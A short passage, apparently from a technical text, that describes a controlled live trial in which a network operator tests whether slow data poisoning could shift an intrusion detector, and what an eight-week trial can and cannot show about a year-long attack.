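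The operator can answer these questions with a live trial that puts the network at little risk. An authorised team sends harmless traffic and marks every inserted point in the provenance records. The operator trains a test copy of the detector on this traffic, but removes the traffic from the training data for the detector in service. For the target, the team can use an unusual but harmless connection instead of a real exploit. The analysts should not know when the trial takes place, though someone has to be able to stop it.

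The trial takes as long as the attack it imitates, and a year-long trial gives one result for one network. An operator may learn more from an eight-week trial that checks the simulation. If the test copy has moved about as far by week 8 as the simulation predicted from the same share of the data, the simulated results for the rest of the year are more credible. If it has moved much further, the operator should find out why before trusting those results. Agreement at week 8 would not show whether the analysts would notice the attack by week 30, because a shorter trial can't show how people respond to a change that takes months.
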